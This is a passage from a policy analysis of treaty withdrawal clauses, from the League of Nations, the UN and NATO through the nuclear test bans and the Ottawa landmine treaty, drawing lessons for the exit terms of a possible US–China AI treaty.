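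Many of these exits were routine, such as automatic departures from old labour conventions that newer ones had replaced. Of the treaties from the first five years after the Second World War, 14% had lost at least one member, a much higher share than among recent treaties.

The count also misses departures that would be more relevant to AI. It excludes bilateral treaties, such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, treaties with no withdrawal clause, threats to leave, and withdrawal notices that governments retracted before they took effect. It also ends long before the second Trump administration's withdrawal from the UN climate convention, the subject of the Vermont Journal of Environmental Law's *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations* (2026).

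The low withdrawal rate does not show that exit terms keep members in. States may stay because they joined only treaties that suited them, or because leaving would hurt them in ways the treaty does not specify. *Damaged Relations* (2023), in the American Journal of Political Science, reports that fellow members ratify 7–8% fewer treaties with a state after it leaves. An easy exit can even prevent departures. In Daßler and colleagues' model, the majority avoids driving weaker members out because it knows they can leave.

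### Terms bargained away before signature

All of this research has a selection problem, because researchers can count only the treaties that survived negotiation. If a government whose membership is essential objects to an exit term, the other negotiators will often weaken or drop it, so the terms most likely to keep that government out are gone before the treaty opens for signature.

In a hypothetical set of 100 negotiations, every first draft contains a harsh exit penalty. In 60 of them, a major power threatens to stay out, and the negotiators delete the penalty. In the other 40, no major power objects, and every major power joins. The penalty would have kept a major power out of 60 treaties, but a researcher who looked only at the final texts would find 40 treaties with harsh penalties and full participation by the major powers, and might conclude that penalties do no harm.

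Real treaties seem consistent with this. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) reports that 70% of the sampled agreements have a withdrawal clause. Only 13, around 6%, have no withdrawal clause, no escape clause and no fixed end date. Helfer knows of no international instrument that expressly prohibits withdrawal. The closest example may be the 1934 treaty under which Cuba cannot end the American lease of Guantánamo Bay without US consent. That treaty binds the weaker country for the benefit of the stronger one, so it is a poor model for an agreement between two great powers.

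Selection can also make penalties seem to keep more states out of treaties than they do. Drafters have most reason to include penalties when cheating is tempting, and states may avoid those treaties because the underlying problem is hard. This could explain some of the 85% fall that Peacock and colleagues found, even though they controlled for each agreement's subject and obligations.

As a partial remedy, they looked separately at states that joined an agreement late and so were less likely to have shaped its terms. Among these states, long notice still multiplied the odds of signing by about four, and penalties cut the odds by almost 90%. This makes it less likely that the main results merely reflect states signing treaties they had designed for themselves. But the check can't account for terms that negotiators had already rejected, or for treaties that collapsed before there was anything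 to sign.

The United States and China would probably help write any AI treaty they joined, so late joiners are a poor guide to how they would behave. An exit term that either found intolerable might never reach the final text. Evidence of such terms is more likely to appear in abandoned drafts, negotiating records and ratification debates.

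## The United States and three security pacts: the League, the UN and NATO

Between 1919 and 1949 the US Senate voted on three security treaties, and the records show which terms senators fought over. They rejected the League of Nations, which a member could leave after two years' notice. They approved the United Nations Charter, which has no withdrawal clause, and then the North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO and which no member could leave for twenty years. If hard exit terms put senators off, the League should have been the easiest of the three to approve.

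Senators may have objected more to losing control over what the United States would have to do as a member than to being unable to leave. The treaties differed a good deal in how far they limited that control.

| Treaty | How a member could leave | Who decided what the United States had to do | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| League Covenant | Two years' notice, if it had met its obligations | Disputed, because members made a standing promise to defend one another | 38–53 as written; 49–35 with reservations (56 needed) |
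| UN Charter | No clause | The Security Council, where the United States has a veto | 89–2 |
| North Atlantic Treaty | Not for 20 years, then one year's notice | Each member for itself | 82–13 |

### The League's exit clause

The Covenant, the League's founding treaty, was the first part of the Versailles peace treaty with Germany. An early draft did not mention withdrawal. When President Woodrow Wilson met members of Congress in March 1919, they raised this and three other omissions, and Wilson had all four corrected in Paris. An April newspaper report (Georgia Historic Newspapers, 1919) also traces the exit clause to criticism in the Senate.

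The final wording of Article 1, given in the State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, allowed a member to withdraw "after two years' notice of its intention so to do". By the time it left, the member had to have fulfilled "all its international obligations and all its obligations under this Covenant". The article did not specify who would judge this, and some Americans thought the League's Council would.

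Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, addressed withdrawal from the League in the first of his fourteen reservations. In the version reproduced in Teaching American History's *Reservations to the Treaty of Peace with Germany*, the United States would be "the sole judge" of whether it had met its obligations. Congress could give notice of withdrawal by a concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature. The reservation kept the two years' notice, although The Spectator told its British readers in November 1919 that it would let America leave at any moment. The Senate adopted the reservation by 50 votes to 35.

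President Wilson met the Senate Foreign Relations Committee at the White House on 19 August 1919, and the transcript is in the committee's *Treaty of Peace with Germany* (1919). Senator William Borah asked who would decide whether a country had fulfilled its obligations, as the Covenant required before it could leave the League. "Nobody," Wilson replied, and he said the only restraint would be world opinion. Warren Harding, then a senator, asked why the condition was there at all, and Wilson described it as an argument to the conscience of the nations.

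Wilson objected to putting this interpretation into the resolution of ratification because other governments, including Germany's, would then have to accept it, and he expected them to add reservations of their own. Lodge's resolution did require at least three of Britain, France, Italy and Japan to accept the reservations in an exchange of notes before ratification could take effect, as Teaching American History's *The Senate and the League of Nations* shows.

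Later events bore out Wilson's reading of the clause, as the condition about obligations did not keep Italy or five other members in the League. The League's Council found in 1935 that Italy had violated the Covenant by invading Ethiopia, but Italy gave notice in 1937 and its membership ended on schedule two years later. According to the State Department, Honduras, Hungary, Nicaragua, Paraguay and Peru all owed the League money when their memberships expired.

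### The larger fight over Article 10

In Article 10, League members promised "to respect and preserve as against external aggression" one another's territory and independence. According to Salem Press, Lodge feared that this would take vital decisions away from Congress. Under his second reservation, the United States would have no such obligation unless Congress accepted it in the particular case.

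Wilson told the committee that Article 10 was a moral obligation, not a legal one, and that Congress would remain free to decide whether to fight. The Council could only offer advice, and because it had to be unanimous, the United States could block advice it disliked. But Wilson also called Article 10 the backbone of the Covenant. When Senator Philander Knox asked about a case of obvious aggression that only force could repel, Wilson answered that the United States would be under "an absolutely compelling moral obligation" to take part. Breaches of certain other articles would trigger an automatic boycott, and Wilson conceded that the United States would have no choice about joining it.

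In *Letter of the Honorable Elihu Root to Senator Henry Cabot Lodge*, Root, a Republican and former secretary of state, advised the Senate to refuse its consent to Article 10 altogether but only to clarify the withdrawal article.

The votes on the individual reservations distinguish less clearly between withdrawal and Article 10, because the Article 10 reservation passed by 46 votes to 33, much the same margin as the one on withdrawal. Wilson's conduct is better evidence. He could accept the substance of Lodge's position on withdrawal, but on a speaking tour that September he said that a reservation like Lodge's on Article 10 would amount to rejecting the Covenant.

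On 19 November 1919 most Democrats followed Wilson's advice and voted against the treaty with Lodge's reservations, and it failed 39 to 55. The treaty without reservations also failed, 38 to 53. Lodge's side then made the reservations easier for the allies to accept: their silence would now count as acceptance. When the Senate voted again on 19 March 1920, 21 Democrats broke with Wilson and supported the treaty with reservations. It won a majority, 49 to 35, but fell seven votes short of the required two thirds.

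So most of the senators who voted that day were willing to join the League on Lodge's terms. The United States stayed out because 23 Democrats remained loyal to Wilson and a dozen Republicans opposed the League in any form.

The Senate distrusted the treaty's duties, and an easy exit was not enough to win its approval. Senators still cared about exit, since they had asked for the withdrawal clause and then tried to strengthen it.

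### A veto in place of an exit clause

Japan, Germany and Italy all used the League's exit clause in the 1930s, and Helfer cites the wave of departures as one reason the UN Charter has no such clause. The Charter instead protects the strongest countries by giving them a veto in the Security Council.

The UN Security Council can order sanctions or military action against a state. The original Article 27 of the UN Charter, printed in the UN yearbook for 1946–47, required seven of the Council's eleven votes for such a decision, including the votes of all five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China). A permanent member must abstain when the Council votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, but it can veto sanctions or force against itself.

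The veto also covers changes to the Charter. An amendment binds every member once two thirds of them ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. *Termination of Membership in the United Nations* (1960) points out that an ordinary member can therefore be bound by an amendment it rejected, which cannot happen to a permanent member.

The permanent members gain less from an exit clause than other members do, because they can block rule changes and new demands, which are a common reason to leave an organisation.

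Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a leading Republican, was a member of the US delegation at the San Francisco conference that wrote the UN Charter. The State Department's *Minutes of the Sixty-Sixth Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945) record a discussion on 8 June of a clause that would let a state leave the UN if it could not accept an amendment. Vandenberg complained that the clause would give other nations a way out but not the United States, because it could always veto the amendment. He wanted a complete exit clause or none.

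The State Department's *Minutes of the Sixty-Seventh Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945) record that the argument continued the next morning. Vandenberg and Tom Connally, the Democrat who now chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, both wanted the Charter to state a general right to leave. Vandenberg drew applause from his colleagues by acting out a public meeting where someone asked whether the United States was free to leave, and he had to answer by reading aloud two evasive paragraphs that a Belgian delegate had drafted.

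Leo Pasvolsky, a State Department official, thought that an exit clause would weaken the UN, and that states would have less reason to leave it than they had to leave the League, because the UN could also take action concerning non-members. John Foster Dulles, an adviser to the delegation, preferred to say nothing about withdrawal and noted that the US Constitution did not mention leaving either.

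The delegates insisted on the veto throughout, though they changed their minds about exit from one day to the next. Pasvolsky said that the United States could not join unless it could control amendments. Connally planned to tell the smaller countries that the wording of the voting rules was essential to American membership. Both senators on the delegation would have liked an exit clause, but the delegation did not make one a condition of joining.

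The conference left withdrawal out of the Charter and adopted a declaration on it instead. The declaration called continued cooperation the highest duty of members, but said the organisation would not force a member to stay if it felt it had to leave "because of exceptional circumstances". Such circumstances included cases where the UN could not keep the peace, or could do so only at the expense of law and justice, or where a member could not accept an amendment.

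Some delegates wanted to forbid withdrawal from the UN. Others answered that many countries might have trouble ratifying the Charter if membership were permanent, according to *Termination of Membership in the United Nations*. Negotiators used this participation argument to defeat the proposal.

Senators therefore had good reason to think that the United States could leave the UN. At hearings in July 1945, one senator worried that it could never quit, and Vandenberg replied that it could do so whenever it chose, according to a cable in Papers Past, *Chance to Quit?*. He thought leaving would bring adverse public opinion and the loss of the economic and military advantages of membership, according to the Spectator (1945). The vote of 89 to 2 on 28 July is therefore weak evidence that the Senate would accept being locked in, but better evidence that it did not insist on a written exit clause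 when the United States had a veto.

The veto alone may not explain why senators accepted the UN Charter in 1945 after refusing the League Covenant in 1919. Wilson had pointed out that the League's Council also needed unanimity, so the United States would have had something like a veto there. But Article 10 bound members before the Council met, and the boycott was automatic. Under the Charter, the United States has to join in sanctions only if the Security Council decides on them, which it cannot do over an American veto.

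Supplying troops depended on separate agreements with the Council. On the day of the vote, President Harry Truman promised in a statement to the Senate that he would ask Congress to approve those agreements (Congressional Record, 1945). His last reassurance to senators was therefore about their control over American forces.

### Twenty years without an exit

The UN veto did not help Western European countries that feared the Soviet Union, because the Soviet Union also had a veto. In June 1948 the U.S. Senate (1948) passed the Vandenberg Resolution, which encouraged the president to join regional defence arrangements. The resolution also favoured a voluntary agreement to give up the veto on peaceful settlements and the admission of new members, but not on the use of force.

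The twelve countries that signed the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949 had disagreed about how long it should bind them. Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had already committed to a fifty-year alliance in the Brussels Treaty of 1948, and the French wanted a similar term from the United States. American negotiators wanted a much shorter one, and Portugal thought even twenty years was too long. As a compromise, Article 12 lets any member call for a review after the treaty has been in force for ten years, and Article 13 lets a member leave only after twenty, on one year's notice.

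Western Europe could not defend itself against the Soviet Union without American help, and its governments remembered that the United States had stayed out of the League after helping to win the First World War. A long waiting period before withdrawal made the American commitment to NATO more credible because it would bind later presidents as well as Truman.

The negotiators argued just as hard over Article 5, the promise of mutual defence. In the Brussels Treaty, members had promised an ally under attack all the military and other aid in their power. An early draft of the Atlantic pact called for whatever military or other action might be necessary. Connally and Vandenberg thought this came too close to an automatic commitment to go to war. In the final text, an attack on one member counts as an attack on all, but each member takes "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of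 armed force". This kept the mention of force for the Europeans while leaving the choice of action to each country, as the senators wanted. Article 11 adds that members will carry out the treaty according to their constitutional processes.

Some senators still wanted further safeguards. Arthur Watkins, a Republican from Utah, proposed reservations to the North Atlantic Treaty stating that the United States had no obligation to use armed force unless Congress agreed. They resembled Lodge's reservation on Article 10 of the League Covenant, which the Senate had adopted in 1919. The Senate rejected Watkins's reservations by wide margins, and supporters of the treaty argued that the text already preserved Congress's freedom to decide.

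Robert Taft, the best-known of the 13 senators who voted no, criticized the waiting period. He complained that the pact would put the United States at the mercy of eleven other countries' foreign policies for twenty years. He objected to the pact's content, and thought the length of the commitment made it worse. The 82 senators who voted yes evidently found the content more acceptable than he did.

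A country loses less by being unable to leave a treaty if it can decide for itself how much to do under it. Under Article 13 of the North Atlantic Treaty, no member could give notice to leave until August 1969, when the treaty had been in force for twenty years. In 1966, President Charles de Gaulle took French forces out of NATO's military command and had allied troops leave French soil, but France remained a party to the treaty. No member gave notice when the twenty years ended.

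The same freedom made the American promise less reliable. Europeans could be sure that the United States would still be a member of NATO in 1960, but they could not tell from Article 5 how many soldiers it would send if they were attacked.

### Other explanations for the votes

Three votes over thirty years cannot isolate the effect of one treaty term, and a good deal else had changed.

Party conflict is an obvious rival explanation for the League's defeat. Republicans controlled the Senate in 1919, Lodge and Wilson detested each other, and Wilson had taken no leading Republican to Paris. Franklin Roosevelt and Truman avoided that mistake by involving Republicans in creating the UN. In 1943 both houses of Congress passed resolutions in favour of an international organisation, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations, feedback from members of Congress shaped the government's talks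 with its allies. Origins' *The Signing of the United Nations Charter* calls two Republicans, Vandenberg and Dulles, "invaluable additions to negotiations" at San Francisco.

Democrats also controlled the Senate in 1945 and 1949. But a Republican-controlled Senate passed the Vandenberg Resolution by an overwhelming majority, so party control cannot be the full explanation. Early consultation probably matters more, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the treaties' terms, because senators who take part in negotiations can get the terms they want.

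The threat from abroad had changed too. When the Senate voted on the League, Germany had just lost a war. By the time it voted on the North Atlantic Treaty, communists had taken power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union had blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. In the worked example's terms, staying out had become less tolerable, which would make senators more willing to accept almost any condition, including a long lock-in.

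Another difficulty is that NATO's Article 5 is quite close to what Wilson said Article 10 of the League Covenant meant. He told senators in 1919 that the United States would have complete freedom of choice about using force. If that was true, the League and NATO demanded similar things, and the opposite results must have come largely from politics and fear. Still, it mattered that the North Atlantic Treaty's text includes this discretion, while Wilson offered only a verbal assurance.

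The senators' bargaining is more informative than their final votes. Early in 1949, during the Berlin blockade, Senators Connally and Vandenberg were alarmed enough to want an alliance, but they still insisted on changing Article 5 of the draft North Atlantic Treaty. They then accepted a treaty that no member could leave for twenty years. In the UN negotiations at San Francisco, the American delegation gave up an exit clause that its leading senators wanted, but it kept the veto. Party conflict and the Soviet threat do not explain why the Americans put control first in both negotiations. The claim that the Senate cares more about control than about exit therefore fits the bargaining well but only partly explains the final votes.

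NATO's treaty requires each member to take only such action as it deems necessary. An AI treaty could not do the same, because a limit on AI chips would achieve little on those terms. The United States would therefore be accepting fixed duties together with a costly exit, a combination the Senate did not face in any of these cases.

A veto would be easier to copy, and the three votes fit the earlier evidence that a veto could make strict exit terms more acceptable. But if the veto also covered punishment, as it does at the UN, the treaty body could never punish the United States or China while it was a member. A country that left would lose that protection, which would be a reason to stay.

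### The 2023 law on leaving NATO

Since August 1969, members have been able to leave NATO with only a year's notice. In 2023 Congress made leaving harder for the United States. Donald Trump had repeatedly questioned the alliance during his first term, and two senators, the Democrat Tim Kaine and the Republican Marco Rubio, proposed barring presidents from withdrawing on their own authority. Congress put the rule into the annual defence bill, which Joe Biden signed that December.

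Section 1250A of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2024 forbids a president to suspend, terminate or withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty without the consent of two thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. It also bars the government from spending money on an unauthorised withdrawal and requires the president to notify Congress at least 180 days ahead.

No ally made the United States adopt this law, and the country would face no penalty for leaving NATO. The burden falls on a president who wants to leave, who would have to persuade Congress or defy it. Defying Congress might work, because the Taiwan case left the president's power to withdraw unsettled. A later Congress could also repeal the law.

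Lodge's withdrawal reservation would have let Congress take the United States out of the League without the president. The 2023 law stops the president from taking it out of NATO without Congress. Although only the first would have made leaving easier, both measures favored giving Congress more power over the decision, which suggests that legislators are partly guarding their own authority. Senators might then be more willing to accept costly exit terms in an AI treaty if Congress had to approve any withdrawal.

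The law does not change Article 5. A president who could not get permission to leave NATO could still decide, if an ally were attacked, that very little action was necessary.

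## The nuclear test bans of 1963 and 1996

When senators voted on the League, the UN and NATO, they cared more about control than about exit. In July 1963, though, American negotiators told the Soviet Union that the Senate might reject a nuclear test ban without a withdrawal clause. The Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which included one, by a wide margin. It later rejected the broader Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 with nearly the same clause.

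| | Partial ban, 1963 | Comprehensive ban, 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden tests | In the atmosphere, in space and under water | All nuclear explosions, including underground |
| Ground for leaving | Supreme interests | Supreme interests |
| Notice period | Three months | Six months, with a statement of reasons |
| Inspections | None | On-site, if enough members agree |
| US Senate vote | 80–19 | 48–51 |
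| China | Refused to join | Signed but has not ratified |

### Who wanted a way out

The American version of the withdrawal clause was originally much longer. In August 1962 the United States and Britain presented two drafts, one banning all nuclear tests and one leaving underground tests legal. Under the narrower draft, a state could leave if another member broke the treaty, or if its security was endangered by a test carried out by a non-member or by someone who could not be identified. It first had to request a conference of the members and explain itself there, and it could give notice only once the conference had ended or 60 days had passed. Arthur Dean, the American delegate, said the procedure was meant to make any attempt to leave a very serious act, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1962).

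Washington worried about one outsider, China, which was working on its first bomb. Moscow had a similar worry about France, an American ally that already had the bomb. Averell Harriman, President John F. Kennedy's envoy, raised China with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on 15 July 1963. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev looked around the table, asked where China was and suggested that Harriman go to Peking, if he could get a visa.

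The next day the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asked the Americans and British to drop the withdrawal clause. He accepted that any state might one day have to reconsider the treaty, but he thought that saying so in the text would weaken the treaty in the public's eyes. Lord Hailsham, the chief British negotiator, agreed that it was hard to talk about divorce while getting married, but he still wanted a clause because both sides had already said what might make them reconsider. According to Harriman's *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*, he told Gromyko that Washington would feel differently if Moscow could assure it that China would join within a reasonable time or would not become a danger. Gromyko could give no assurances about China.

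On 17 July Harriman also argued that Senate approval might be impossible without the withdrawal clause, which he called "absolutely essential," according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*. An article in the American draft allowed nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, and many Americans had high hopes for them. Gromyko also disliked that article, and Harriman said he believed the United States could drop it if the Soviet Union accepted a withdrawal clause.

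Harriman and Fisher's *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18* gives the text of the withdrawal clause Harriman offered that day. It required a state to consult the others and give at least 60 days' notice. Unusually, the notice would count only if the state gave it between 60 and 120 days after the violation or test that prompted it, so a government could not use an old grievance to withdraw years later.

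### An exit that was too easy

On 18 July the Soviet side gave way and produced its own withdrawal clause. It described leaving as an exercise of national sovereignty, required notice and allowed a state to leave if "extraordinary circumstances" arose. Officials in Washington disliked the clause because it made leaving easier than the American drafts did.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, doubted that the Senate would approve such a clause. He expected senators to conclude that the commitment meant nothing if a state could leave for reasons unconnected with nuclear tests. He added that the Soviet Union had given roughly the same justification when it resumed testing in 1961 (U.S. State Department, *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18*). Rusk told the negotiators in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* that the Soviet version would create a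 "totally illusory arrangement" and that the Senate would undoubtedly reject it.

So American officials expected the Senate to object to a treaty with no exit, and also to one that was too easy to leave. Negotiators often exaggerate opposition at home to win concessions, and Harriman invoked the Senate for this purpose at nearly every session. But Ball's warning and Rusk's telegram were secret, and neither man had any reason to bluff his own colleagues. The evidence that a treaty with no exit would have failed is a little weaker, because much of it comes from what Harriman told Gromyko. But Washington's readiness to trade away peaceful nuclear explosions suggests that it believed its own argument.

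Rusk's telegram also explains why a withdrawal clause need not make a treaty look weak. A state can always abandon a treaty if its supreme interests are in danger, but it has a right to do so only if international law or the treaty grants one. Leaving without that right, in circumstances everyone had foreseen, would damage respect for treaties in general, and a withdrawal clause would avoid that.

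### How the wording arose

On 19 July Harriman asked for the clause to refer to a nuclear explosion in one of the forbidden environments, and hinted that the talks might break down over this. Gromyko objected to pointing a finger at a possible violator, even an unnamed one. Hailsham asked whether Gromyko would reject any mention of a nuclear event, even one that did not imply a violation. "Yes, indeed!" he replied, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*.

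Harriman thought that the Soviet Union might be afraid of being taken for the violator, and pointed out that the explosion could be anyone's. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, write instead that Gromyko wanted to avoid any hint to China that the clause was written with its future actions in mind. If they are right, Harriman's reassurance did not address Gromyko's concern, because Gromyko did not want to mention an explosion by somebody outside the talks.

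On 20 July Gromyko offered a compromise in which the circumstances had to be "related to the contents of the treaty", as the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 239 from Moscow, July 20* shows. Senior American officials discussed the clause the next day. John McCone, the director of the CIA, accepted it but wanted a shorter notice period, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963).

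Harriman settled the rest on 22 July by changing only the English translation. "Contents" became "subject matter" and "circumstances" became "events", as the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22* records.

Article IV, which Hansard's *HC Deb 25 July 1963 vol 681 c1962* (1963) prints in full, makes the treaty unlimited in duration. A party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this treaty" have put its supreme interests in jeopardy, and it is the only judge of whether they have. The treaty dropped the 1962 draft's conference, its list of events and its time limit on old grievances. It also did not require a departing state to say what the events were. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which North Korea later left, added a duty to explain them to the other members and the UN Security Council.

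The withdrawal clause in the 1963 treaty is vague partly because the United States wanted it to cover Chinese nuclear tests and the Soviet Union would not let the text mention them. The clause is only slightly narrower than a right to leave for any reason, because a determined government could connect almost any military threat to nuclear weapons.

### The Senate, China and the unused exit

The Senate consented to the treaty on 24 September 1963 by 80 votes to 19, after almost three weeks of floor debate, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Nobody can tell how many of the 80 votes depended on Article IV. Senators had other reassurances too. Each of the three original parties could veto amendments, and the treaty allowed underground tests, so the United States could go on developing weapons. The country carried out most of its 1,054 nuclear tests after the treaty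 took effect.

Kennedy also promised to keep the country ready to resume testing in the atmosphere, one of the safeguards the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted in return for their support. Dean had insisted in 1962 that any test ban must allow preparations for testing. The right to leave was more useful to the United States because the country kept the laboratories and test sites it would need after leaving.

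China refused to join. In a statement of 31 July 1963, it called the treaty a fraud that would preserve the three powers' nuclear monopoly and restrain the countries they threatened. It complained that the three powers could still test underground, and called instead for the complete destruction of nuclear weapons. China wanted its own bomb and had never tested one, so an easier exit would hardly have changed its mind. Harriman suggested in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that Khrushchev expected this refusal and hoped to isolate China by getting nearly every other country to sign.

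On 23 July, Kennedy and his advisers discussed how to respond to China. They would not leave the treaty just because China refused to sign, but they would reconsider if China was about to test a weapon, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*. China exploded its first bomb, in the atmosphere, on 16 October 1964. The United States stayed in the treaty. The Soviet Union also stayed in, although France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974. No member has ever used Article IV to withdraw.

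American negotiators had called the exit clause essential, but it went unused when the event they had in mind took place, barely a year after ratification. The clause may still have mattered, because the United States might not have joined without it. Helfer's comparison with an insurance policy fits well here, since people may be unwilling to go without cover even if they never make a claim.

### The ten-year exit that Clinton gave up

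When negotiations on a comprehensive ban began in Geneva in 1994, the United States wanted a second, easier way out that would let any member leave ten years after the treaty took effect without claiming that its supreme interests were in danger. American officials were not sure that the country's warheads would remain safe and reliable if they could never test them again.

Many states without nuclear weapons disliked the proposal because it made a permanent ban look like a ten-year one. They had some leverage because members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were due to decide in the spring of 1995 whether to extend it indefinitely, and the United States badly wanted that extension. On 30 January 1995, President Bill Clinton's national security adviser, Anthony Lake, announced that the United States was dropping the ten-year exit.

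This episode complicates the participation argument, because the easy exit reassured one country and put off others.

Clinton then looked for reassurance that did not require other countries' agreement. On 11 August 1995 he backed a ban on nuclear explosions of any size, with several safeguards. Under one of them, if the secretaries of defense and energy told the president that they could no longer certify a type of weapon critical to the American deterrent, he would be prepared, in consultation with Congress, to leave the treaty under its supreme-interests clause and test the weapon.

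The treaty text did not change, but Clinton had announced in advance which event the United States would treat as grounds for withdrawal. Harriman had wanted the treaty itself to name a specific trigger, and Clinton showed that a government could declare one on its own.

### Why the Senate said no in 1999

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Republicans controlled the chamber, and the Foreign Relations Committee under Jesse Helms held the treaty for two years. Democrats pressed for a vote, and the Republican leaders scheduled one with about two weeks' notice. Supporters soon realised they would lose. Clinton asked for a postponement, and 62 senators signed a letter in favour of delay, but the vote went ahead on 13 October 1999. The treaty got 48 votes, 19 short of the 67 it needed. Only four Republicans supported it.

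Opponents had two main objections. They feared that the American arsenal would become less reliable, because the program to maintain it with computer simulations and laboratory experiments was still unproven. They also doubted that anyone could detect very small or well-hidden explosions, and worried that Russia or China might cheat while the United States complied.

The exit clause only partly addressed these concerns. It helped with the fear that the arsenal would become unreliable, but a president who invoked it for that reason would have to tell the world that an important American warhead might not work. A senator could reasonably doubt that any president would do so. The clause did little to protect against secret tests, because a government has to know that others are cheating before it can leave in response.

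Party conflict probably mattered as much as either objection. Earlier that year the Senate had tried Clinton after his impeachment, and the rushed timetable left little chance of winning over doubtful Republicans. In 1963, by contrast, Kennedy consulted senators of both parties during the talks and sent some of them to Moscow for the signing.

General John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs whom Clinton had asked to study the Senate's objections, thought that an exit option could still help win senators over. In January 2001 he recommended that the Senate and the administration review the treaty together ten years after ratification. If they still had serious doubts about its value, the president would be prepared to withdraw. This revived much of the idea that Clinton had abandoned in 1995, but the review would be only an American arrangement, and the supreme-interests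 clause would stay in place. George W. Bush opposed the treaty, so nobody found out whether the review would have won more votes.

The two Senate votes are not directly comparable. The 1996 treaty went much further, because it would have ended all explosive testing, and it raised detection problems that the 1963 ban avoided. Easy exit may have helped in 1963, when the main worry was a test by a country outside the treaty, which everyone would notice, but it was not enough in 1999. It is doubtful that the ten-year exit would have changed the result, because it would have had to win over 19 senators and would have done nothing about secret tests.

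### A signature without ratification

China signed the comprehensive ban on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. It had carried out what it said was its last test that July, after a series meant to improve its weapons. It therefore gave up less than it would have in 1963, and signing kept it from standing almost alone against a treaty that most of the world wanted.

During the talks China argued hard for the treaty to allow peaceful nuclear explosions, but gave way near the end. It also pushed to make on-site inspections difficult to approve, and the final text requires 30 of the 51 votes on the treaty's Executive Council to approve one. Like the American senators of 1919 and 1949, China seems to have cared a good deal about control.

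Signing committed a country to little, because the treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries, including China and the United States, have all ratified it. After the US Senate rejected the treaty, China had little reason to ratify first. Its government has long said that it supports the treaty and has submitted it to the National People's Congress. It has not publicly blamed the exit clause for the delay in ratifying.

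The comprehensive ban was still not in force in April 2026, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026). Russia ratified it in 2000, but in November 2023 Vladimir Putin signed a law withdrawing the ratification, a step he presented as matching the American position. Russia remains a signatory. In October 2025 Donald Trump announced that he had ordered tests of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 an American official accused China of secretly carrying out a small nuclear explosion in 2020, which China denied.

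These governments don't need the exit clause, because it applies only once the treaty is in force. Russia revoked its ratification without giving six months' notice or naming any extraordinary events, and a costly exit term would not have stopped it. An AI treaty that could not take effect until a long list of countries ratified it could have the same weakness. Its exit terms might not apply for years, while members watched each other for signs of a race.

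### If leaving had carried a penalty

If the 1963 treaty had required a departing state to close its test sites and hand over its testing equipment, it would have removed one of the Joint Chiefs' conditions for supporting it, which was that the United States stay ready to test. The penalty would also have applied to a country that left only in response to another country's bomb. The United States could not stop China from testing, and the Soviet Union could not stop France. Gromyko, who would not accept even a hint in the text that a party might violate the treaty, would hardly have agreed to a penalty for leaving. On this evidence, the penalty would probably have prevented the treaty.

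Neither country left the 1963 treaty, so costly exit terms would never have applied to them. But governments have to judge exit terms by what they fear when they sign, and in 1963 both feared what a country outside the treaty might do. Finke expects members of an AI agreement to want a plausible way out too.

A penalty might have been easier to accept if it had exempted states that left because a country outside the treaty had tested a nuclear weapon. Such a penalty would need a list of the events that excused leaving. The 1962 draft shows that lawyers could describe such events quite precisely, but the negotiators of 1963 had to drop that draft's list to reach an agreement.

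A penalty for leaving would have made the Senate less likely to approve the 1996 test ban when it voted in 1999. Many opponents worried that the United States might have a warhead it could not certify without a test, and the penalty would have punished it for leaving the treaty in that case. The penalty would also have done nothing to a country that stayed in the treaty and cheated. Some of the 48 senators who voted for the treaty might have voted against it.

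It is harder to guess how China would have reacted in 1996 to a penalty for leaving. It had carried out 45 tests, against more than a thousand by the United States, so it had less data to rely on if its warheads developed problems. The penalty would therefore have worried Beijing more than Washington. China might still have signed, knowing that the penalty could not apply until both countries had ratified.

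## The landmine ban and its bar on leaving in wartime

Both nuclear test bans let a government leave if it decided that its supreme interests were in danger. The first draft of the 1997 treaty against landmines had the same clause, but the final text requires a member at war to stay until the war is over. The United States had wanted a right to leave when under attack, and it never joined, nor did China. In 2025 five members near Russia gave notice in peacetime that they would leave, while Ukraine, already at war, tried to suspend the treaty instead.

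The treaty, usually called the Ottawa Convention, forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person touches them or comes near. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, and they can ask for more time to finish clearing.

### How Article 20 works

*Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997) reproduces the withdrawal clause, Article 20. A state that wants to leave must notify the other members, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and give "a full explanation of the reasons". Its withdrawal takes effect six months after the Secretary-General receives the notice. But if the state is "engaged in an armed conflict" when the six months run out, it stays bound until the conflict ends.

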